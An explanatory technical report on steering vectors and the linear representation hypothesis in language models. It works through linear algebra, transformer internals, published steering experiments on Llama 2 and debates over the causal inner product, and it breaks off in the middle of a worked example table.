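# Linear subspaces and steering vectors in language models: when directions add, when they scale, and when they do not

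## What are subspaces, spans and steering vectors?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list many times before it makes a prediction. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher adds to the activations of a running model to change what the model writes. It might make the text more cheerful or turn the conversation to weddings.

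Steering uses terms from linear algebra, the mathematics of adding and scaling vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many researchers hold that models represent concepts as directions among their activations, a family of claims known as the linear representation hypothesis. This report uses "the span argument" for the further inference that, because vectors add and scale, their effects on behaviour do too. The argument combines a fact about sets of vectors with a claim about what a model does with them, and distinguishing the fact from the claim requires a few definitions.

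### Vectors, subspaces and spans

In this report, a vector is an ordered list of numbers. Vectors with the same number of entries add entry by entry, so (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1). Scaling a vector multiplies every entry by the same number, so 3 · (1, 2) = (3, 6). You can draw a vector with two entries as an arrow on paper, and one with three as an arrow in a room. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Meta's Llama 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, too many to draw, but add and scale in the same way.

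A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains the zero vector, the sum of any two of its members (closure under addition), and every multiple of each member, including negative multiples (closure under scaling). For example, the vectors in the plane whose two entries are equal form a subspace, which is a straight line through the origin. It contains (2, 2) and (−5, −5), their sum (−3, −3), and every multiple of either. In three dimensions, the vectors whose last entry is 0 form a subspace, which is a plane through the origin. The zero vector alone is also a subspace, and so is the whole space.

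If the set contains any vector x, the condition about zero follows from the other two, because closure under scaling means the set also contains −x, and closure under addition means it contains x + (−x) = 0. The linear algebra notes of Wichita State University give this proof and add that the closure properties "are qualities of the subset" rather than of the vectors in it, so a single vector such as (2, 2) can't be described as closed.

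The span of some vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. For example, the span of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) includes 2 · (1, 0, 1) + 3 · (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5). It consists of all vectors whose third entry is the sum of the first two, which form a tilted plane through the origin. A span is always a subspace. It is the smallest one that contains the original vectors, because any subspace that contains them must also contain their weighted sums.

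Adding (1, 1, 2) to the list would not enlarge this plane, since it is the sum of the other two vectors. Vectors are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the rest. Independent vectors that span a subspace form a basis of it, and every member of the subspace can be written as a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way. The number of vectors in a basis is the dimension of the subspace. Every basis of the tilted plane has two vectors, so its dimension is 2. The plane has infinitely many bases, including (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so a subspace does not single out any particular directions inside it. Spanning a plane does not make two vectors special either, since two lists of 4,096 random numbers will almost certainly span one.

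### Three sets that are not subspaces

The line y = x + 1 misses the origin and is not closed under addition or scaling. It contains (0, 1) and (1, 2), but not their sum, (1, 3), or the double of (0, 1), which is (0, 2). A subspace shifted away from the origin like this is called an affine subspace. Steering also produces an affine subspace. If h is an activation and v a steering vector, the multiples αv form a line through the origin, and the steered activations h + αv form a parallel line through h. This second line misses the origin unless h is a multiple of v.

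A cone only has to be closed under multiplication by positive numbers. One example is the quarter of the plane in which both entries are zero or more. Every positive multiple of (1, 2) stays inside it, but −1 · (1, 2) = (−1, −2) falls outside. This cone is also closed under addition, so it fails to be a subspace only because it is not closed under multiplication by negative numbers. Some cones are not closed under addition either. For example, the two half-lines running right and up from the origin together form a cone, but (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) lies on neither.

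The circle of radius 1 around the origin is not closed under addition or scaling. Adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a vector of length about 1.41, and doubling (1, 0) gives one of length 2. The circle still spans the whole plane, so activations that span a plane may fill it or lie only on a ring inside it.

### Linear maps

Closure is a matter of sets. Linearity, in the sense that bears on the effects of steering, is a matter of functions. A function f is a linear map if it has two properties:

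- additivity: f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)
- scaling: f(cu) = c · f(u), for every number c

The function f(x, y) = 2x − y is linear. For example, it takes (1, 2) to 0 and (3, −1) to 7, and it takes their sum, (4, 1), to 7. Squaring is not linear, since 1² + 2² = 5 but (1 + 2)² = 9. A function's outputs can also scale when its input is multiplied by a positive number, yet fail to add. An example common in neural networks is max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling its input always doubles its output, but its outputs for 1 and −1 add up to 1, while its output for 1 + (−1) is 0.

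Multiplying by a matrix is always a linear map, and every linear map from one finite list of numbers to another is multiplication by some matrix. A linear map followed by a fixed shift, such as 2x + 1, is affine. Changes in an affine map's output add, although the outputs themselves do not. In this example, raising x by 3 raises the result by 6 wherever x started. An affine map would be good enough for steering, because steering is about changes.

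The multiples of a steering vector form a subspace whatever the model does with them. Whether doubling α doubles the change in behaviour depends on the function from activation to behaviour, which in a language model is the rest of the network. That function need not be linear, just as squaring is not a linear function even though the number line it acts on is a subspace.

### A token's path through a transformer

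Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network made of many layers of the same design. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. This vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: the running activation of a token, from which each layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one layer's work as

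h(new) = h(old) + attention update + feed-forward update

and Llama 2 7B repeats it 32 times. The attention update draws on the whole sequence of tokens, while the feed-forward update treats each token separately, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out. The plus signs are as linear as they look. The updates are another matter, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the equations that show why.

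An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, gives a weight to the current token and to each token before it. It multiplies each token's activation by a matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. This would be a linear map if the weights were fixed, but the head computes them from the activations. It multiplies pairs of activations together to get scores, then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Adding a steering vector can therefore change both what a head passes along and how much each token contributes.

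The feed-forward part multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a non-linear function such as max(0, x) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both multiplications are linear, so additivity fails because of the function between them.

Before each of these parts, most modern models normalise the activation. RMSNorm, the variant Llama 2 uses, divides an activation by the square root of the average of its squared entries (and then rescales each entry by a learned constant, left out here). For (3, 4), the divisor is about 3.54 and the result is about (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8), the divisor is twice as large, so the result is the same. Doubling the whole activation therefore doesn't change the output. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average entry first. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can treat LayerNorm as an affine map if the divisor is treated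 as a constant. This simplifies the analysis of an unmodified model, but adding a steering vector generally changes the divisor.

After the last layer, the model normalises again and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. This multiplication is linear. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total to give probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits are equal, each has a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 gives the first token 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%, so equal increases in the lead produce shrinking increases in probability. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, equal the difference between the logits, so they rise by the same amount each time. An effect that looks linear in log-odds can therefore look saturated in probability.

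Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", a phrase that has been widely repeated. Their paper studies transformers of at most two layers, with no feed-forward parts and with normalisation set aside. In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. He grants that it is a sum of the layers' contributions, but points out that even a network without a residual stream is "linear" in that sense, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. He also notes that adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v, or some simple function of v, to the activation several layers later, because every layer in between computes a different contribution from its altered input.

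Hewitt has the stronger argument about steering. The sum is real, and one can use it to calculate how much each component contributed directly to a logit in a completed run, but not what the contributions would have been after an intervention. Hewitt does accept that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, though many models normalise that layer's activation before computing the logits. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the equations for one such model, Qwen-2.5, in which the log-odds are linear in the normalised activation but not in the raw one.

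Some recent designs also replace the plain sum because, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, the activation usually grows with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. For the same reason, a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the activation in later layers. The team behind the Kimi models used a weighted sum instead. The model computes the weights from the earlier layers' outputs, so they can change with the input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same method.

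### Making a steering vector and adding it

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Run the model on examples that show some concept and on examples that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract. Suppose activations had only two entries:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (6, 2) | (5, 2) |
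| Without it | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). To steer the model, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. If h = (1, 3), a strength of 1 gives (4, 4), a strength of 2 gives (7, 5), and a strength of −1, which should push away from the concept, gives (−2, 2). The later layers then process the new activation as they would any other. The size of the change depends on the length of v as well as on α, so strengths from different experiments are comparable only if the researchers have put their vectors on a common scale.

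If the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same v. In the table, the three differences are (3, −1), (3, 3) and (3, 1). Their first entries are identical but their second entries vary, and this variation is lost in the average. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between v and the first difference is 0.8, and between v and the second it is about 0.89.

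Subramani and colleagues described steering vectors in 2022, but they found theirs by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no such search, only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a strength, and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen layer and position. With the "Love" and "Hate" vector added, a model given the words "I hate you because" continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose activations have 1,600 entries, adding a weddings vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing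 wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averages the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite, so most of what the prompts share cancels out. The researchers added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that matched "hallucination" was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with a strength of 1 and 0.42 with a strength of −1. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want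 to hear, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so steering in either direction lowered the probability slightly. Larger strengths made the model's free-form writing worse, and the researchers kept to a limited range.

### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Unlike adding v, applying a linear probe leaves the activation unchanged. The probe multiplies each entry by a fitted weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. Weights of (3, 1) and a threshold of 12 separate the six activations in the table. The examples with the concept score 13, 18 and 20, and those without it score 5, 6 and 10. The unsteered h = (1, 3) scores 6 and the steered (4, 4) scores 16, so the probe classifies the concept as absent before steering and present after. This result describes only the activation, and the model's output may or may not change accordingly. The probe's weights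 here are the same as the steering vector, but probes that researchers fit by other methods generally point in a somewhat different direction.

Real activations have to carry many concepts at once, probably more than they have entries. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how such directions interfere. Each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, so moving one unit along any of them also changes the reading on each of the others by −0.5. No arrangement of three directions in a plane avoids interference entirely, because at most two can be at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many internal units as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many units have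 written to the stream as it has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries, so the directions cannot be linearly independent, and any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. Training the network to use only a few directions narrows the choice to one. Each dictionary direction can also serve as a steering vector, without the need to collect contrasting examples. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 comparison these directions steered less well than differences of means, though later work improved the results by choosing more carefully among the directions.

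## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, popularised the usual wording of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found five papers that had used the name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Researchers use the name for different claims about how many concepts have directions, what a probe can read, and what happens when someone adds a vector to an activation. One of these claims can be true where another is false, and steering depends mainly on the claim about adding vectors.

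### All features or some

Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. The weak version is that networks represent some of the features they use as linear directions, and the strong version is that they represent all of them this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because many examples of linear features do not show that features are typically linear. He also argues that a network can encode knowledge without having a vector for it. In a chess program, for example, the rule for how a knight moves might be spread over many circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents it.

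If the strong version were true, every feature a model uses would have a direction that researchers could look for. The weak version implies only that some features have one, so researchers have to check each case. The weak version is also hard to refute. As Lee and colleagues point out, one counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and there are several (some models place the days of the week on a circle, for instance), but a defender of the weak version can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

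### Features that add and scale

Neither version specifies what makes a representation linear. Chris Olah names two properties in *What Is a Linear Representation? What Is a Multidimensional Feature?* (2024). "Composition as Addition" means adding their vectors combines features, and "Intensity as Scaling" means a more intense feature has a proportionally longer vector. Suppose (2, 0) stands for a faint red and (0, 1) for a circle. A faint red circle is then (2, 1), and a circle twice as red is (4, 1).

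On this definition, a feature can take up several dimensions, as long as it adds to other features and scales with intensity. Olah notes that addition works if the feature is orthogonal to the others, or almost orthogonal under superposition, though this condition is not necessary.

Olah's two properties describe a linear map from features to activations, but steering depends on the map from activations to output.

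### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three readings of the hypothesis:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors along a single line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read off the probability that the concept takes a given value.
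- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then make all three precise for the last step of a language model, where

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x (in Llama 2, taken after the last normalisation), γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the word y, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. A concept W has two values in a fixed order, such as male ⇒ female, and each pair of words Y(0), Y(1) differs only in that value. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Sex and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not.

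A vector γ_W is an unembedding representation of W if, for every pair of words,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) ∈ Cone(γ_W), where Cone(v) = {kv : k > 0}

The definition uses a cone because the sign matters. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" may differ in length, but both must point from male to female. A subspace would also allow differences that point from female to male.

The second definition concerns final activations. A vector λ_W is an embedding representation of W if λ₁ − λ₀ ∈ Cone(λ_W) for any two final activations that satisfy

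P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀)

for every concept Z causally separable from W. The first condition means that λ₁ makes the concept more likely, and the second that it changes nothing else. The texts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are the kind of pair the researchers have in mind.

Their Theorem 2.2 connects the unembedding representation to measurement. For any final activation λ,

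log [P(Y(1) | λ) / P(Y(0) | λ)] = k · (λ · γ_W), with k > 0

The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, λ · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))), which equals k(λ · γ_W) by the definition of γ_W. The number k depends on the pair of words, but γ_W is the same for every pair, so it serves as a probe for the concept. Unlike γ_W, a probe fitted to examples can also pick up correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a fitted probe for sex might respond to French.

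Theorem 2.5 connects the embedding representation to intervention. For any concept Z causally separable from W,

P(Y = Y(1, Z) | Y ∈ {Y(0, Z), Y(1, Z)}, λ + αλ_W) increases with α

P(Y = Y(W, 1) | Y ∈ {Y(W, 0), Y(W, 1)}, λ + αλ_W) does not depend on α

In words, steering along male ⇒ female makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and leaves "King" as likely relative to "king" as before. A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows why this requires a different vector from the probe's:

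| Word | king | queen | King | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vector | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

Going from male to female always adds (2, 0), so γ_W can be (1, 0). Going from lower to upper case always adds (1, 1). A vector that changes sex but not case must have a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a dot product of zero with (1, 1), as (1, −1) does. Adding (1, −1) with strength α raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2α and does not change the log-odds of "King" over "king". Adding the probe direction (1, 0) with the same strength also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2α, but it raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by α as well.

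In this setting, adding any vector u, meaningful or random, at scale α changes the log-odds of y₁ over y₀ by α · (u · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))). Adding two vectors changes the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. Scaling and addition therefore follow from the softmax formula and don't depend on the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is about which log-odds change and which stay the same.

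### Why probes and steering vectors transform differently

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the gap between (1, 0) and (1, −1) by asking what happens to each kind of vector under a change of coordinates. Suppose two models always produce the same output, but the second stores the first entry of each activation at twice the size, and its later weights compensate. The matrix

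A = [2 0; 0 1]

The matrix A converts activations from the first model to the second. The activation h = (1, 3) becomes Ah = (2, 3).

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it changes as they do: v = (3, 1) becomes Av = (6, 1). A probe has to keep giving the same score. With weights w = (3, 1), the score of h in the first model is 3 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 6. To get 6 from (2, 3), the weights must become (1.5, 1), since 1.5 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 6. The general rule is that v becomes Av while w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. In this example,

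A⁻ᵀ = [0.5 0; 0 1]

In the first model, the probe and the steering vector had the same entries. In the second, their cosine similarity is 0.91, and it would be 0.32 if A stretched the first entry tenfold. Adding the probe weights (1.5, 1) to activations in the second model is equivalent to adding (0.75, 1) in the first, which is a different intervention from adding (3, 1).

The two rules agree when A is a rotation, because then A⁻ᵀ = A. If A also enlarges every vector by the same factor, the rules give the same directions but different lengths. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule, apart from sending everything to zero, converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. A nonzero conversion requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Comparing the directions of a probe and a steering vector therefore assumes a way to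 measure angles, and adding the probe's weights to an activation also assumes a scale for lengths.

Such changes of coordinates are possible inside attention heads. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged, but can change the cosine similarities between keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that each claim needs a definition of when two representations count as the same.

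### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues deal with the same freedom at the last layer. Stretching all the unembedding vectors and shrinking the final activations to match leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it does not single out any inner product, including the ordinary dot product, as the right one.

They chose an inner product by requiring that causally separable concepts be orthogonal. Such a causal inner product has the form

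⟨a, b⟩_C = a · Mb

for a suitable matrix M, with ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to form a basis, Mγ_W points along λ_W. The matrix therefore turns the probe direction into the steering direction.

Finding M directly would mean estimating directions for thousands of concepts, so the researchers added an assumption. They assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of causally separable concepts are statistically independent. For example, knowing that a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption determines M except for one positive number per dimension. The researchers had no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. The resulting estimate of M is Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how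 the entries of the unembedding vectors vary together across the vocabulary.

In the four-word vocabulary,

Cov(γ) = [1.25 0.25; 0.25 0.25]

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 5]

Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the steering vector found by hand above. The method gives the exact answer in this example because the vocabulary contains every combination of sex and case once, which a real vocabulary does not.

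### The tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including noun ⇒ plural, country ⇒ capital and English ⇒ French, using between 4 and 63 pairs of words for each. They estimated γ_W as the average difference between the vectors of the paired words. To test the estimate, they left out one pair at a time and checked whether its difference pointed the same way as the average of the rest. For 26 concepts, the differences aligned with the average far better than those of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

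Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product, but the ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. The ordinary dot product gave a broadly similar pattern in Llama 2, which surprised the researchers, but not in Google's Gemma 2B, where the causal inner product still showed the pattern. The French ⇒ Spanish direction also worked as a probe for separating French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male ⇒ female direction did not.

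To test steering, they took 15 texts that the model would continue with "king", such as "Long live the", and added λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the final activation at strengths from 0 to 0.4. The male ⇒ female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". The lower ⇒ upper vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" but not those of "queen" over "king", and the French ⇒ Spanish vector changed neither. With the male ⇒ female vector, the most likely word after "Long live the" changed from "king" without steering to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 onwards.

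The last change departs slightly from the theorem. "Queen" ranked above "queen" at strengths of 0 and 0.1 and below it afterwards, whereas a perfect male ⇒ female vector would not have changed their relative odds. The theorem holds only approximately here because pairs of real words are only roughly parallel. The softmax formula makes log-odds change linearly with strength for any vector, so their straight-line rise is not evidence for the hypothesis.

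### Log-odds within a pair and probabilities overall

Theorem 2.5 covers only two words at a time, but the model assigns probabilities to all words at once. Suppose we add "the" to the four-word vocabulary, with the unembedding vector (0, −3). At λ = (0, 0), each of the five words has a probability of 20%. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from 0 to 2, as the theorem requires. But the probability of "queen" stays at 20%, while "king" falls to 3% and "the" rises to 54%. A milder version of this happened in Llama 2 with the text "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", where at a strength of 0.4 the most likely word was "woman", with "queen" second.

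Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) returned to this problem in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch", for the same reason that Yao and colleagues give. They gave Gemma 3 4B the words "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and steered it from the base form of a verb to the third person, such as from "maintain" to "maintains". With ordinary addition, the model gave a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

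Their alternative, dual steering, averages all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the words' current probabilities, adds the probe vector to that average, and then looks for the activation that would produce the result. As the steering strength grows, the activation follows a curve. They prove that this method changes the rest of the distribution as little as possible if the probe captures the concept perfectly and the probabilities factor into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, but in their tests dual steering still disturbed unrelated words less than addition did. Addition did well when words from the concept's pairs already had nearly all the probability. So even at the last layer, moving the activation in a straight line is not always the best way to change one concept alone.

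### Would random concepts pass the same tests?

The near-orthogonality in Llama 2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0 and typically differs from it by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) add that the causal inner product weakens the evidence further. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to "whitening" the unembedding vectors, or transforming them to vary equally in every direction. This tends to make them orthogonal whatever they stand for.

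Their simplest example has six tokens, the letters a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes all six vectors orthogonal. If we then call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes", and divide the bleggs into further invented kinds, these categories have the geometry predicted for meaningful ones. Llama 2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so the effect can only be approximate there.

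The critics ran their own tests on Gemma 2B, using the code from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. That follow-up paper extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. In the critics' tests, categories of unrelated objects showed the same orthogonality as categories of animals, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness also appeared orthogonal. The critics object that, if so, steering along a single direction could not move a model both towards joy and away from sadness.

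Kiho Park had replied to an earlier version of the criticism, Golechha and Nandi's *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024). He pointed out that their plot of joy and sadness didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine similarity with the vector for sadness was 0.22. His team also argued that some texts make both "sad" and "joy" likely, so one shouldn't expect the two vectors to be opposites.

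Park also described new controls for the follow-up paper's prediction that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". In one control he replaced "animal" with a random concept, and the orthogonality disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this result uninformative, and the algebra supports their view. If r is a random vector and m is the vector for "mammal", then (m − r) · r is roughly −r · r, which is never zero.

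In a more convincing control, shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words preserved the orthogonality only when the words used for "mammal" were also among those used for "animal". When Park estimated the two vectors from separate words, the orthogonality disappeared in the shuffled version but remained in the real one. High dimension alone cannot explain why vectors estimated from separate sets of words share the right component.

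This supports the claim about hierarchies, but the near-zero values between separable concepts in Llama 2 are still weak evidence, because random concepts would produce them too. It is also weak evidence that steering for sex didn't affect capitalisation, since most random vectors wouldn't have affected it either. The better evidence in the 2024 paper is that left-out pairs of words pointed along their concept's direction and that related concepts overlapped, because random vectors would do neither.

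### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with statements about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Whether such a statement is true can depend on the dataset. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems in one test of analogies and under 30% in a larger one. The choice of feature matters as much. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but identified whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was with 99% accuracy.

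The survey's definition also separates forming a representation from using it. A model has formed a linear representation of f if some matrix B and shift b satisfy

average over x in D of loss(B · h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at layer l, f(x) is the true value of the feature, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. The model uses the representation if changing h(x) in a specified way produces the corresponding change in its output. A probe can establish only the first, since the later layers may ignore what it reads.

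Steering requires the model to use a direction, and the theorems of Park and colleagues address such use, but their scope is narrow. They apply only to concepts that single-token word pairs can express. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way, and these are among the behaviours people most want to steer. The theorems also rely on the formula P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), which holds only for the activation that goes directly into the unembedding, and Park and colleagues make no claim about intermediate layers.

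Most steering takes place in those layers. The survey found that probes and steering vectors usually work best around the middle of a network. For example, Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 15th layer of a 28-layer model was the best place to steer for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness. A vector added there passes through 13 more layers before it reaches the unembedding, and the theorems do not cover what those layers do to it. The survey lists the reason the middle works best as an open problem, since existing theory explains linear structure only at the end of the network.

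## When does an argument from span to behaviour work?

The span argument has four steps:

1. Adding v_A to a model's activations raises behaviour A by one unit.
2. Adding v_B raises behaviour B by one unit.
3. Activation space is closed under addition and scaling, so it contains h + αv_A + βv_B for every activation h and all strengths α and β.
4. Therefore, adding αv_A + βv_B raises A by α units and B by β units.

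Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and step 3 is true of any vector space, but step 4 does not follow from them. Closure guarantees only that the sum is another list of numbers of the right length, which the next layer can take as input. The layer's response to that input need not be linear, as the squaring example showed.

Step 4 needs four more premises:

- The response is affine, at least over the range of activations that steering reaches, so that effects scale with strength and add.
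- v_A doesn't change B, and v_B doesn't change A.
- The steered activation stays in the region where the model writes normal text.
- A and B can vary independently in the output.

Step 4 can fail without the premise about side effects, even if the response is perfectly linear. Suppose each unit of v_A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, while each unit of v_B raises B by 1 and lowers A by 0.2. Strengths of 2 and 2 then raise A by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and B by 2 + 1 = 3, instead of raising each by 2. If the response is linear, anyone who has measured the side effects can find the right strengths by solving two equations in two unknowns. Here, strengths of about 2.18 for v_A and 0.91 for v_B raise each behaviour by 2.

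The premise about normal text matters because a vector can raise A while making the output incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a model's preference for a concept from its "utility", its ability to answer the prompt coherently. Their invented example of high preference with low utility is a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". They assume that the activations a model handles well lie near a low-dimensional set, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from that set. Curves based on this assumption fit their measurements closely, which supports the assumption but does not establish it, because the researchers chose a flexible family of curves and did not locate the set itself.

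Adding steering vectors from a subspace gives another vector in that subspace, but the sum may still move the model's activations far from those it normally produces. Those activations need not form a subspace, just as the points on a circle don't. The sum also tends to be longer than the individual vectors. For example, nine perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 3, so the sum may move the activations too far even if each vector is safe alone.

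### Four words at the last layer

This example uses a four-word vocabulary and assumes the premises hold. As in Park and colleagues' theory, a word's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final activation h.

| Word | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vector | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The first entry is 1 for female words and the second is 1 for French words. Let h = (−1, −1). The logits are then 0, −1, −1 and −2, so "king" is the most likely word. P(female) is the probability of "queen" plus that of "reine", and P(French) is the probability of "roi" plus that of "reine".

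| Vector added | P(female) | Log-odds of female | P(French) | Log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| (4, 0) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.27 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.27 | −1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

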